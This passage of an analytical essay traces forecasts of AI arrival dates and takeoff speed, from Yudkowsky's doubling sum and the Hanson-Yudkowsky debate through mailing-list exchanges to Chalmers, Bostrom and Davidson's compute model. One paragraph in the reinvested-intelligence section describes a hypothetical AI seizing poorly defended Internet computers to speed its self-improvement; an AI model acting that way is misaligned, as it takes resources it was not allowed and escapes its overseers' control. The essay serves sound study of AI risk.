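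The arrival date in another version of the essay differs by fourteen years, but the takeoff still lasts four years. *Singularity*, a message the economist Robin Hanson sent to the Extropians list, quotes a longer text in which computers reach human equivalence "at around 2035" (Hanson, 1998). Their speed then doubles in two years, again in one year and again in six months, and goes to infinity six months after that. Yudkowsky was still revising the essay in May 2001, the date on *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001). Fehlinger may have got the 2035 he remembered from the longer text Hanson quoted, in which case Yudkowsky had used the year in his own essay, as a date for the hardware.

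The longer text also describes a takeoff without feedback. If computers kept doubling in power every two years after reaching parity with humanity, they would be 32 times as powerful ten years later and would supply about 97 per cent of the world's computing power. Yudkowsky called this projection very pessimistic. He called even the four-year version fairly pessimistic, because it improves only the speed of thought, not its quality.

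### The case from software

An AI that designs faster chips has to wait for someone to make them, but an AI that rewrites its own code can run the new version at once. Rewriting code could therefore cut the first round of improvement from two years to weeks or less. Yudkowsky developed this form of the argument in *Singularity Analysis* in 1998, as a reply to Max More, a co-founder of the Extropy Institute. More was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would lead immediately to drastically superintelligent machines.

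*Singularity Analysis* describes the loop with three quantities. *Power* is the computing hardware available to the AI, *efficiency* is how much intelligence the AI gets out of that hardware, and *intelligence* is what the AI can do. A more intelligent AI is better at optimising its own code, which raises its efficiency, which raises its intelligence again. Power stays roughly fixed in the short run, but the loop needs no new chips.

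Whether the loop keeps going depends on how much efficiency each gain in intelligence adds. If it adds very little, the gains shrink towards nothing and the AI reaches a *bottleneck*. If each gain leads to another at least as large, the AI has reached what Yudkowsky called the Transcend Point. He expected an early bottleneck, when the AI could speed up its existing parts but did not understand its own architecture well enough to design new ones. Lenat's Eurisko had stalled at a similar point because it could not program new domains for itself. Once through the bottleneck, Yudkowsky expected, the AI would make "a sharp snap upwards" that started below human level and quickly passed it.

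He had two main reasons for thinking that the snap would not stop at human level. One was that an AI with every human ability would also have a computer's speed and accuracy. He imagined a chess player with Garry Kasparov's judgement and the abilities of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, which could check a million moves in a moment whenever it needed to. An AI that combined human and computer abilities in this way when programming would write better code than its builders.

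The other reason was that the first seed AI might have hardware to spare. It might be so badly written that it needed a hundred times the power of a human brain. If it then learned to run as efficiently as a brain, its old level of intelligence would take up only 1 per cent of its machine, and it could use the other 99 per cent to become smarter. But if human programmers were more efficient than evolution, the first AI might run on a tenth of a brain's power and have no surplus. In that case Yudkowsky thought it could stay at around human level for years, with ten years as his upper limit.

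Yudkowsky also made the best case he could for More's view. All humans have roughly the same intelligence, so perhaps evolution ran into a general bottleneck there, and AIs would stop at the same place. He answered that genes and the growth of neurons wire the human brain, not human intelligence, so a bottleneck in that process is little evidence about a mind that can redesign itself. This weakens the analogy but does not show that the AI would keep improving. Yudkowsky said several times that More could be right, and described the essay as a series of educated guesses.

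In May 2001 Yudkowsky applied the idea to different kinds of hardware. Finney had pointed out on SL4 that an AI might need the Internet's computers to become superhuman, but have to be superhuman already to use them. Yudkowsky thought this was unlikely to matter, because he expected software to be the main constraint. If programmers made smooth progress, the AI would first be good enough to take off using the whole Internet, then a month or two later on the fastest supercomputer, and a month or two after that on whatever machine its developers had used.

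Those months are the gaps between possible starting dates, and he does not estimate in the message how long the takeoff itself would last. A project confined to its own computers would be ready only a few months after one that could use the Internet. He wrote that ten million people could still die during a delay of that length at the current death rate, but that the delay would probably not determine whether the singularity happened.

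### Reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky made a fuller case in late 2008, in a debate with Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for very rapid self-improvement. The foreword describes the subject as whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly, without mentioning when such AIs might exist.

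In the chapter "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. An investor who spends the interest gets the same amount every year, while one who buys more bonds gets compound growth. Human researchers had produced roughly exponential progress without being able to improve their own brains. An AI could use its gains to improve the mind that produced them. Yudkowsky thought this should make progress depart sharply from its old curve and either peter out or explode. A slow takeoff would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, and he thought this "soft takeoff keyhole" would be hard to hit.

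The size of the keyhole depends on the length of the first round. If the first doubling takes two years, no value of *r* gives a takeoff of less than two years, so avoiding a sudden takeoff doesn't require *r* to fall in a narrow range. If it takes a week, ten doublings take ten weeks even if the rounds never get shorter. For those ten doublings to take five to twenty years, each round would have to take between about 1.7 and 2 times as long as the one before. That range is narrow enough to give Yudkowsky's argument some force, but only for someone who already accepts a first round of about a week.

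Yudkowsky's evidence for high returns came mostly from the brain. The human brain is about three times as large as that of a typical primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex is six times as large. If intelligence grew only with the logarithm of computing power, increases this small should have achieved very little. Instead they came with language, science and technology. Small changes near the human level might therefore have large effects in an AI too. Yudkowsky said the comparison with chimpanzees only "lightly suggests" a threshold of this kind, because the two lineages separated long enough ago for many complex adaptations to add up.

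He also described how an AI's progress could suddenly speed up. Suppose an AI runs on a thousand processors and would need fifty years to make the improvements it has planned. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the Internet and gains 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if that makes it only ten times faster at improving itself, the improvements would take five years instead of fifty. Every later improvement to its code would also run on the larger system, which might make the process self-sustaining.

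He did not think anyone could calculate the course of a takeoff, because real progress would include jumps and bottlenecks that the feedback would magnify. He made only qualitative predictions, and the chapter gives no year for the takeoff to begin.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson objected to the feedback argument from the start. In the 1996 exchange, he said that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a better argument for computing power doubling every two subjective years. In his 1998 message, he argued that if research effort drove the rate of improvement, doubling times should have fallen as the number of computer researchers grew. He believed they had not fallen in proportion, but he did not have the figures and asked the list for them. He also doubted that hiring twice as many researchers the following year would make hardware improve twice as fast.

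If keeping the doubling time constant took more and more researchers, then each doubling took more work than the last, so *g* was greater than 1. If the workforce had doubled with every doubling of speed, *g* would be 2, *r* would be 1, and the sum would be infinite. In 2008 Yudkowsky replied to this kind of comparison by distinguishing more minds from better ones. He argued that four chimpanzees do not add up to one human, and that a thousand scientists who read each other's papers do not equal one scientist who has absorbed all the papers. This limits what the history of research can show about a single fast mind. But some of the growth in effort may have gone into problems that were getting harder, and a fast mind would face those too.

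Hanson's main example in the debate was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had realised by 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and his team spent years doing so. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that those "usually accumulate from a large community of tool builders and users". He asked why a small team of AIs, or a single one, should do better on its own.

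Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop had too little *recursivity*, his term for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Engelbart's tools helped his team but left their brains unchanged, while an AI could change the system that does its thinking. Hanson answered that he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs would accumulate more of an advantage than human teams with tools. Their central disagreement was whether a self-improving AI could generate most of the insights it needs. If it still depended on the rest of the economy for them, each round of improvement would be slow.

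Years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky compared their positions using the physics of the first nuclear reactor. A reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies out if it is below 1. In the 1942 Chicago pile, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes, because a small fraction of the neutrons came out late. Had they all come out promptly, the same *k* would have doubled the count every tenth of a second. How fast growth happens therefore depends on both the return from each round and the delay before the next.

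In this comparison, the AI Yudkowsky described has a return well above 1 and almost no delay, since it can rewrite its software or acquire more computers without waiting for new chip factories. He placed Hanson's view at slightly more than 1, noting that Hanson had not confirmed the description. In Hanson's view, AI progress would depend for some time on the whole world economy, which would eventually double in size every one to twelve months. Hanson therefore also expected growth far faster than anything in history, but spread across many firms and machines.

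Yudkowsky closed the paper by proposing research on these growth curves, which he thought people might be able to formalise and test. He listed the timing of an intelligence explosion among the questions they probably could not answer.

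## Where were the two claims blended, and where were they kept apart?

List members mostly blended the two claims when quoting one another's forecasts but separated them when arguing for either one. The clearest examples of blending are three exchanges on the Extropians list between August 2001 and January 2002.

### Hixson's curve

In August 2001 a list member, Charles Hixson, reread *Staring into the Singularity*, the essay whose sum comes to four years. He started the sum in March of that year with a doubling time of eighteen months, and made each later doubling take half as long as the one before. The doublings then take 18 + 9 + 4½ + … = 36 months, so the curve "goes vertical" in March 2004.

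His arithmetic is right, but the sum is meant to begin when machines as capable as human researchers take over the research, and Hixson began it with the computers of 2001. Yudkowsky disputed both the date and the speed of the takeoff. He replied that the sum was "a metaphor, not a projection", and that without such machines there was no reason to expect anything in March 2004. He added that if human-equivalent AI did exist, the curve would probably go vertical after a couple of weeks, not a couple of years, because the AI could improve its software and take over more hardware.

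Hixson accepted that he had put in the numbers himself. He had taken his own range, 2005 to 2030, from Vinge, and a result before 2005 had shocked him. But he disagreed that the feedback would start only with AI. Computers already took part in nearly every phase of chip design, so he thought the loop had begun years earlier and ran slowly because it still depended on human engineers.

Here Hixson had a real disagreement with Yudkowsky. If the loop starts gradually, there is no single event from which to time the takeoff, and arrival date and takeoff speed both become questions about the shape of one curve. He still needed evidence that the loop was speeding up. In the 1998 debate on the singularity, Damien Sullivan had also described engineers using each chip to design a faster one, and saw no reason why the result should be explosive rather than merely exponential. The eighteen-month doubling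 time already included whatever help the design tools gave. Hixson believed the doubling time was shrinking but admitted he had too few data points to tell the current rate. On his schedule, the second doubling would have taken only nine months, from September 2002 to June 2003.

### Names for the schools

That October Yudkowsky asked the list to imagine, as an exercise, that everything they did with their lives had to be finished by 2008 to do any good. Spike Jones (2001), in *Re: Posthuman Politics*, replied by asking for names for the schools of thought on the singularity, according to their time frames. He listed the terms he already knew, "hard take-off, gradual, The Spike". The first two describe how long a takeoff lasts, not when it happens. But Jones kept the two claims apart in his own forecast of a hard takeoff in about fifty years.

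Dan Clemmensen answered that members were quantitative people who sorted themselves mainly by projected date. He gave 2006 for himself, 2008 for Yudkowsky and 2020 to 2050 for most "mainstream" projections, though newer ones seemed closer, at 2015 to 2020. Yudkowsky corrected his entry, giving a probability curve that peaked at 2008 to 2010 and fell below 5 per cent at 2005 and 2020. The curve assumed that the Singularity Institute existed and that no nuclear war or similar disaster occurred. Neither man mentioned hard or gradual takeoffs.

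Jones's forecast arrival date differed by more than forty years from Yudkowsky's and Clemmensen's, but all three expected an abrupt transition.

In January 2002 Rafal Smigrodzki referred to the singularity coming "as predicted in 2006". Yudkowsky replied that the only person he knew of who predicted that was Clemmensen. Smigrodzki (2002), in *When Singularity?*, explained that he had thought Yudkowsky predicted "a hard take-off Singularity in 2006". He had also searched the archives and reported that Yudkowsky's range in January 2001 was 2008 to 2025, although Yudkowsky had told Fehlinger that month that the range went up to 2020 and that 2025 was far too late. Yudkowsky replied with new dates but did not address the hard takeoff.

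Three days later Clemmensen explained that the 2006 date was arbitrary and came from his 1996 prediction that the singularity would arrive within ten years. He defended it by saying that, as far as he could tell, everybody who had revised a prediction had moved it closer to his. He also described a "phase change" model, in which computers have already created the right conditions and only a single breakthrough is missing. An individual or a small group could then create a superintelligence without warning. The more computing power there was, the smaller the breakthrough would need to be.

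"A hard take-off in 2006" was therefore a fair summary of what Clemmensen thought, but it depended on two separate ideas. The phase-change model doesn't specify a year, and the superintelligence would arrive just as abruptly if nobody found the breakthrough until 2050.

Bradbury (2002), in *Singularity and AIs*, replied that 2016 was a better date than 2006 because of what a takeoff would need. He expected IBM's Blue Gene supercomputer to provide human-level hardware before 2006, but it would fill a room. An AI running on it would eventually stop improving unless software alone could take it much further, and he understood Kurzweil and Moravec to think that clever algorithms might give only a ten- to hundredfold improvement. Otherwise, the AI would have to make its own hardware with advanced nanotechnology or wait for people to supply it. A smooth takeoff therefore required either that nanotechnology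 or a late start, when plenty of idle computers would be available. Bradbury used a view about takeoff to choose a date, which he could do only because he treated the two as separate.

### One question at a time

Hanson drew the distinction explicitly in September 1998. He had tried to focus the list's debate on Vinge's own argument, but gave up when Vinge reduced it to saying that superhuman intelligence was plausible if progress continued for another few years, and that progress after it would be harder to understand. Hanson concluded that Vinge had "dramatic opinions" about how soon superhumans would come and how fast change would follow, but that these were not part of Vinge's concept of a singularity. He complained that Vinge would not defend either opinion. He thought Drexler had done much the same with nanotechnology, expressing strong views in private about when it would come and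 how fast change would follow.

In that debate, Vinge ranked kinds of scenario by likelihood, without attaching years to them. He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff arising from networks of many small processes. The second most likely was no singularity, because people would fail to manage the complexity of software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", a gentle takeoff in which people and machines gradually form a single larger organism.

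Jones also discussed speed without a date. In *how shall the singularity take off?*, written in December, Jones (2001) questioned the hard takeoff he had forecast in October. He imagined an AI developing its own successor while a less capable, misguided AI tried to stop it, like machine Luddites. The result might be a soft takeoff, or a series of failed "Spikelets" before the real Spike. He suggested including this resistance in equations for growth. The resistance term would have been zero throughout history because growth had never been fast enough to provoke it. The scenario does not depend on the year, and Jones did not mention his figure of fifty.

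The SL4 archive has a similar case in a June 2002 thread called "How hard a Singularity?". Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was designing a system called Novamente, disagreed about whether an AI would first master human language or its own source code. Yudkowsky expected code, because an AI could experiment on it quickly without understanding the outside world. Goertzel expected language, because programming requires complex inferences that most people cannot manage. He thought people would teach the AI to think through problems, such as mathematical proofs, by solving them with it.

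The order matters because an AI that understands people long before it can rewrite itself may spend a long time near human level. Goertzel accepted that if Yudkowsky's approach produced a seed AI first, the gap between human-level and vastly superhuman intelligence would be smaller, but he thought this approach very unlikely to work in the foreseeable future. In his view, the route to a more sudden takeoff was also less likely to produce AI soon.

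Kurzweil and Moravec gave early dates without a sudden takeoff. In *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* (2006), the nanotechnology writer J. Storrs Hall reported that Kurzweil expected machines to pass for human in conversation in 2029. LessWrong gives his date for the singularity as 2045. If the first date marks human-level AI, his takeoff lasts sixteen years. Hall wrote that Moravec expected robots to compete with people for work until they had taken all of it and people lived as "idle rich". Moravec's range of dates for the hardware began in 2002, but a labour market takes time to change, and Vinge counted Moravec's book among the soft takeoffs.

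The table places these people by what they wrote. It needs an extra row and column for those who left one of the questions open.

| | Sudden takeoff | Gradual takeoff | Speed left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Soon** (arrival by 2030) | Yudkowsky, Clemmensen, Vinge (his likeliest case) | Kurzweil, Moravec, Vinge (his less likely cases) | Hixson, Bradbury, Eder |
| **Late** (arrival after 2030) | Jones | | |
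| **No date given** | | Hanson | Goertzel |

Kurzweil is in the top row by one year, and only because the rows use dates for human-level AI. He would be in the second row if they used his date for the singularity. Nobody in these exchanges forecast a late and gradual takeoff, perhaps because people with that view had less reason to join lists like these.

### One hardware trend in two arguments

The hardware forecasts of arrival and Yudkowsky's sum both use a doubling time of eighteen months or two years, so a reader can move from one to the other without noticing, as Hixson did.

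Yudkowsky had already described a similar confusion in a March 2000 letter to the programming magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, which he reposted to the Extropians seventeen days before he replied to Hixson. In his account, some people drew graphs to find out when the singularity would come. They graphed computing power, when materials science would reach individual atoms, and when life expectancy would rise by more than a year every year. Others, including himself, speculated "half-seriously" about what would happen after the singularity, and got a curve that went to infinity. People then combined the two ideas and began to count any graph that went to infinity as a singularity. His example was world population, which fitted a curve that reached infinity in 2029 but had nothing to do with smarter minds.

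A curve that reaches infinity in a particular year implies both an arrival date and a takeoff speed, which is how steeply it climbs just before that year. Somebody who pictures the singularity this way gets both claims from one graph and may not notice that they are separate.

Finney and Hanson had shown in 1998 that the hardware trend implies little about takeoff speed. Finney thought that if computing power kept growing, computers would provide most of the world's thinking power within a few decades. Hanson accepted this for the sake of argument but pointed out that total thinking power would then double about every two years, which he doubted was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. The trend on its own gives a date and a gradual takeoff, so a forecaster who predicts a sudden one has to explain why growth would speed up.

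Hall moved from arrival date to takeoff speed within a few paragraphs. He estimated that a human-equivalent machine would need 10 to 10,000 teraops (trillions of operations a second). A million dollars bought 1 teraop in 2000 and would buy 1,000 in 2010. On that curve it bought about 60 in 2006, when Hall was writing, so he concluded that AI with efficient software was already viable if people knew how to program it. He then said that the key step would be a program that learns and extends itself, and that "runaway-AI" might be the first of the big problems to arrive. His hardware figures support the claim about viability, but the runaway depends on the self-extending program, and Hall said it was difficult to tell how near that was.

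### One word for three theses

The word "singularity" covered several claims. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim. Only two of the strong claims concern arrival date or takeoff speed.

| School | Advocates | Strong claim | What it would determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Kurzweil | Technology follows smooth curves, so people can predict when AI will arrive | Arrival date |
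| Event horizon | Vinge | Nobody can predict what happens after smarter-than-human intelligence | Neither |
| Intelligence explosion | Good, Yudkowsky | Each improvement triggers more than one other of similar size, and progress runs at the speed of transistors | Takeoff speed |

Yudkowsky found it annoying when people mashed the three schools into "Singularity paste". He thought that their core claims supported one another but that their strong claims tended to conflict. For example, somebody might extend the current version of Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. This contradicts the event horizon, because it means predicting what minds smarter than ours will do, and the intelligence explosion, because progress should by then be faster than the old curve.

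However, the conflict with the intelligence explosion begins only when smarter-than-human AI arrives, so someone can consistently use a smooth curve to date that arrival and expect an explosion after it. A forecast that the singularity will be both soon and sudden takes its date from the first school and its speed from the third, and it needs evidence for each. Treating the three schools as one theory makes evidence for either claim look like evidence for both.

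In *Reinventing Humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) describes the singularity as the coming of a world without illness, hunger or pollution, where people live as long as they choose. He asks how such a change could be so close without people seeing it, and answers with "the quickening nature of technological innovation". He means that people who expect change to continue at its present pace put the event too far off. The quickening is his reason for an early date, but a reader who came to the passage from Yudkowsky's essay could easily mistake it for a prediction of an abrupt takeoff.

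The Extropians' FAQ had a similar problem. Yudkowsky recalled that it used to define the singularity as the time when technological development is at its fastest. Extropy Institute's *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* lists "What is the Singularity?" and "When will the Singularity occur?" as consecutive questions. Under the definition Yudkowsky remembered, an answer to the second question would date the peak speed of technological development.

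### The missing insight

Some people on the lists believed that a small group could make the decisive discovery. This made AI look near, because the group would not have to wait for the rest of the field, and sudden, because outsiders would see few intermediate stages. In September 1998 Yudkowsky said that with computing power equal to a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could build an AI with transhuman abilities within five years, and that the singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. His stated reason for believing it would happen at all was "Because I, personally, think I can do it."

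Yudkowsky gave separate figures for the wait and the takeoff. If the project had substantially less computing power than a brain, he expected the wait to be ten years instead of five, but he did not change his figure for the takeoff. He made the same distinction in another message from that debate, where he compared AI with surgery to make people more intelligent. He thought surgery would need years of lead time, because it had to begin in infancy to be truly effective. It would also have a slow takeoff, because technology would have to improve people before people could improve the technology. An AI that improved itself would not need that extra stage.

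Yet Yudkowsky's two figures for AI both depended on his confidence in his design. Hanson objected in 1998 that Yudkowsky's analysis assumed a few big wins, when AI seemed to need many small insights. If Hanson was right, AI would probably arrive later and take off more slowly than Yudkowsky thought. The number of missing insights therefore affects both the date and the speed, but even someone who is sure that only one is missing cannot name a year without knowing when someone will find it. Yudkowsky could name a year because he believed he had already found most of what he needed.

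### Plans that needed both

A small project has the strongest case for money and volunteers if AI will come both soon and suddenly. If AI is fifty years away, donors can wait, and if the takeoff lasts decades, governments and larger laboratories have time to step in. *The Plan to Singularity* relied on both claims because its plan was a race against nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky's exercise about 2008 put the same pressure on individual readers. Jones thought it described people who plan no more than eight or ten years ahead. Yudkowsky replied that knowing how to plan for an eight-year cutoff did not restrict him to one, and wrote that sentence three times. But he called planning beyond 2030 "pretty silly" unless there was a nuclear war or a similar disaster, which rules out roughly the last twenty of the fifty years Jones expected to have. Jones had misread the exercise, but he was right that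 Yudkowsky saw little point in Jones's time frame.

Predicting an early date did not necessarily change how people lived. Clemmensen's date was two years earlier than Yudkowsky's, but he was still saving to retire in about 2015 and to send his youngest daughter to college in 2008. He reasoned that his projection might be wrong, and that if it was right, the money would be meaningless anyway.

Kurzweil had no project of this kind to defend. Yudkowsky (2002), in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, complained on SL4 that Kurzweil was wholly devoted to predicting the singularity and met any talk of influencing it with "blank incomprehension". Goertzel more charitably thought Kurzweil was trying to nudge events in a better direction by helping people understand them. Either way, Kurzweil did not need a sudden takeoff to justify his work, which may have made it easier for him to combine an early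 date with a slow transition.

### Authors and readers

Readers did most of the blending. Hixson supplied his own starting date, and Smigrodzki attributed one man's year to another. Hanson, Jones and Goertzel discussed speed on its own, so others on the lists could have made the same distinction.

Yudkowsky deserves a good part of the blame for Hixson's mistake, however. He told Hixson that the sum was not a projection, but he had called it "a fairly pessimistic projection" in the version of the essay that Hanson quoted in 1998. When Hanson challenged it, Yudkowsky said he had meant it only as an illustration of positive feedback. He conceded in a mailing-list message that it was not a plausible scenario, because nothing justified extending an eighteen-month doubling time forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities. But the essay continued to present the year 2021 and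 the four-year sum in a single passage, and Yudkowsky was still revising it three months before Hixson reread it.

These writers also knew that they were using "singularity" to mean different things. Vinge remarked in 1998 that discussions of his work usually spread to quite different ideas. Two days later Yudkowsky posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible, in which the singularity appears to each man according to his profession and the men are still debating at the end. In the parody, Drexler, who works with very fast molecular machines, speaks of high-speed intelligence, while Hanson, an economist, expects a rapid but knowable revolution like earlier ones.

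## Can the date of arrival tell us anything about the speed of takeoff?

We can infer a little about takeoff speed from the arrival date, but only with some view of how hard AI is to build. If AI is easy to build, it may arrive early and take off quickly for the same reason. But at any given difficulty, gradual progress brings AI sooner, because weaker systems help with the research on stronger ones. An early arrival could therefore go with either a fast or a slow takeoff, and the date alone isn't enough to tell which.

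### Chalmers and Bostrom

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned the case for a singularity into a formal argument. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
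2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise applies only if no obstacle arises, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. The first is about arrival date, and the other two together are about takeoff speed.

Chalmers supported the premises on different grounds. One of his arguments for the first was that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. For the third he relied on Good's reasoning about machines that design better machines. A reader who thinks brain simulation will never work can still accept Good's argument.

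Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He chose these periods to be conservative, since Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil had all given much earlier dates. He would have been surprised by human-level AI before about 2040 because he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at over a half. But he did not think "within years" unreasonable for the later steps, so he combined a late arrival date with openness to a quick takeoff.

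His conclusion does not support a hard takeoff in particular. Two steps of thirty years would each count as "soon after", so the argument allows a takeoff of sixty years as well as one of a week.

Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, discussed the two questions in separate chapters. In the first chapter, which is partly about dates, he observed that people in the 1940s often expected human-level machines in about twenty years, and that the expected date had since receded by one year every year. Yudkowsky's calculation of 1997 had assumed a drift of the same size in the other direction. Bostrom attributed the delay to technical difficulties that the pioneers had not foreseen, and thought the size of those difficulties was still an open question.

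The fourth chapter is about what he called the kinetics of an intelligence explosion. He allowed for forecasts like Carol's, with a long wait and then a rapid climb. His formula for that climb is

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

*Optimisation power* is the skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and *recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. The formula is only qualitative, since none of its three quantities has a unit, but it shows why the arrival date is weak evidence about takeoff speed. The date depends on recalcitrance below human level, while the speed depends on recalcitrance above it.

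The date of arrival can be a poor guide to the speed of takeoff. Brain simulation, for example, might arrive late and then improve quickly. Engineers might need hundreds of scanning machines and new ways to interpret the images to run the first simulation of a human brain, but programmers could improve a working simulation by changing the code and seeing what happens. Bostrom thought that AI in general was likely to "swoosh right by" human level, and that a takeoff lasting decades was improbable.

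### When one cause affects both

Early arrival and sudden takeoff might go together if AI is equally hard to improve at every level. Suppose an AI could improve itself with only modest ability, such as skill at rewriting programs but little other knowledge. Researchers might build one soon, because they would not have far to go. The takeoff would also look abrupt, because it would begin before AI had become useful enough to change much of the economy.

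If every gain in AI is hard to make, researchers will take longer to reach human level, and when a machine takes over their work, its gains will be hard to make too. By Yudkowsky's calculation, that makes the takeoff longer. On this view, an earlier arrival is some evidence of a faster takeoff.

In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Yudkowsky argued that the difference between a dull person and Einstein looks large only to humans. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, the two are almost at the same point. AI might therefore take decades to reach the bottom of the human range and then cross that range in about a month. If he is right, we can infer very little about the speed of takeoff from a long wait.

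Bostrom also described a case in which the delay itself makes the takeoff sudden. If human-level AI is late because programmers are missing one key insight, everything else will be ready by the time someone finds it, and the AI may jump from below human level to far above it. This is close to Clemmensen's "phase change", in which only one breakthrough was missing, except that Clemmensen expected the breakthrough soon.

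*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls it "grossly implausible" that one insight would be enough, arguing that this fits neither the slow, steady progress of sixty years of AI research nor the complexity of human intelligence. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, wrote that a last key insight is conceivable for almost any project but seldom turns up in large ones. These are good reasons to doubt that only one insight is missing, but they are not evidence against the claim that if only one is missing, a long delay makes a sudden takeoff more likely.

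If the first human-level AI arrives later, it may also have more idle hardware to expand into, and so take off faster. Commenters in the reading group doubted that the hardware would still be idle, arguing that if extra computers were cheap and useful, developers would already have bought them for weaker systems. One commenter suggested that weaker systems might be unable to use the extra hardware, but conceded that this would require explaining why the ability to use it appeared so abruptly.

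### Why gradual progress can bring AI sooner

The opposite link appears when difficulty is held fixed. Suppose that AI could be easy, needing 10 years of research at today's pace, or hard, needing 20. In a sudden world, AI systems are no help to researchers until the very end, so the pace never changes. In a gradual world, systems that are halfway there are already useful, and the second half of the research goes twice as fast. The gradual arrival times are

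- easy: 5 + 5 ÷ 2 = 7.5 years
- hard: 10 + 10 ÷ 2 = 15 years.

| | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy AI** (10 years of research) | 10 years | 7.5 years |
| **Hard AI** (20 years of research) | 20 years | 15 years |

In both rows, AI arrives a quarter sooner in the gradual world. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that has covered these models at length, makes the same point with a graph in which the curve for a so-called slow takeoff is always above the curve for a fast one.

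But someone who thinks takeoff would be sudden if AI is easy and gradual if AI is hard will compare 10 years with 15 and expect the sudden takeoff to come sooner. This comparison is also legitimate, but it answers a different question because it lets difficulty vary along with suddenness. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Which effect wins depends on how closely difficulty and suddenness go together. Suppose easy and hard AI are equally likely, and let *p* be the probability that easy AI is sudden and also the probability that hard AI is gradual. The average arrival times are then

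sudden: 10p + 20(1 − p) = 20 − 10p

gradual: 15p + 7.5(1 − p) = 7.5 + 7.5p.

The expected arrival times of sudden and gradual AI are equal when *p* is about 0.71. A forecaster who sees no connection between difficulty and suddenness has a *p* of 0.5, and expects sudden AI in 15 years and gradual AI in about 11. One who sees a strong connection, with a *p* of 0.9, expects sudden AI in 11 years and gradual AI in about 14. The two forecasters could agree about everything else and still disagree about which kind of takeoff would come sooner.

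The example allows only two difficulties, which makes working backwards from a date look easier than it is. In practice the difficulty could be anything. AI that arrives after 15 years might have needed 20 years' worth of research in a gradual world or 15 in a sudden one. To tell which, an observer would have to know whether AI had been speeding up the research.

"Gradual" and "sudden" in this example describe the years before human-level AI, whereas a takeoff, as defined here, starts at human level. The two periods are connected, because if machines have already doubled the pace of research, full automation is a smaller step. But a gradual approach can still lead to a short takeoff, as the best-known model of the subject predicts.

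### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built on the organisation's earlier Biological Anchors model in his 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Biological Anchors estimated how much computing it would take to train a human-level AI and when developers could afford it, originally arriving at about 2050. It was a more elaborate version of the mailing lists' comparison between hardware and the brain. It assumed that hardware and algorithms would improve at a steady rate no matter how capable AI became in the meantime.

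Davidson added feedback. In his model, better AI attracts more investment, which pays for larger training runs. Better AI also does part of the research on chips and algorithms. He measured progress in *effective compute*, which counts both the computing used in training and improvements in algorithms that achieve more with the same amount of computing.

He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20 per cent of human work, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of it. The definition depends on what AI is capable of, whether or not businesses have adopted it. This period ends roughly where Vinge's would start.

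The most important input is the gap in effective compute between the two milestones. Davidson thought that human-level AI would take about 10^36 operations to train with the algorithms of 2020. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, took about 10^24 according to Astral Codex Ten, which is twelve factors of ten less. GPT-4 seemed far short of doing 20 per cent of human work, so Davidson subtracted three factors of ten, leaving a gap of at most nine. The brains of more and less able people differ by less than a factor of ten, which suggests that the gap could be very small. He settled on a range from one to nine factors of ten, with the most weight around four.

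The rest of the model estimates how fast AI crosses that gap. On Davidson's central figures it takes about three years, so effective compute has to grow roughly twentyfold a year. Progress is slowed by bottlenecks, because researchers still have to wait for long training runs and new chip factories. Davidson based the strength of these bottlenecks on economic studies of similar cases. In his median scenario, human-level AI arrives in about 2043 and superintelligence follows one to twelve months later.

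A worked example that Astral Codex Ten quotes shows why that last stage is so short:

- If 20,000 researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years.
- If the work is a hundred times harder by the time human-level AI exists, the next doubling takes 4 million.
- The computers that trained the AI could then run about 100 million copies of it on software research, using only a tenth of their capacity.

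Dividing 4 million by 100 million gives 0.04 years, or about two weeks, which the example rounds to a month. Yudkowsky's argument for a sudden takeoff needed a first round about this short, but he had no measurements to derive it from. The division is the weak point because it assumes that 100 million copies can share the work without getting in one another's way. When the blog's author changed the model so that extra researchers added little, it no longer produced an explosion.

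Davidson therefore forecasts gradual progress up to human-level AI and fast progress after it. Most of his range for the last stage is short enough to count as a hard takeoff, but that stage would follow several years of obvious, accelerating change.

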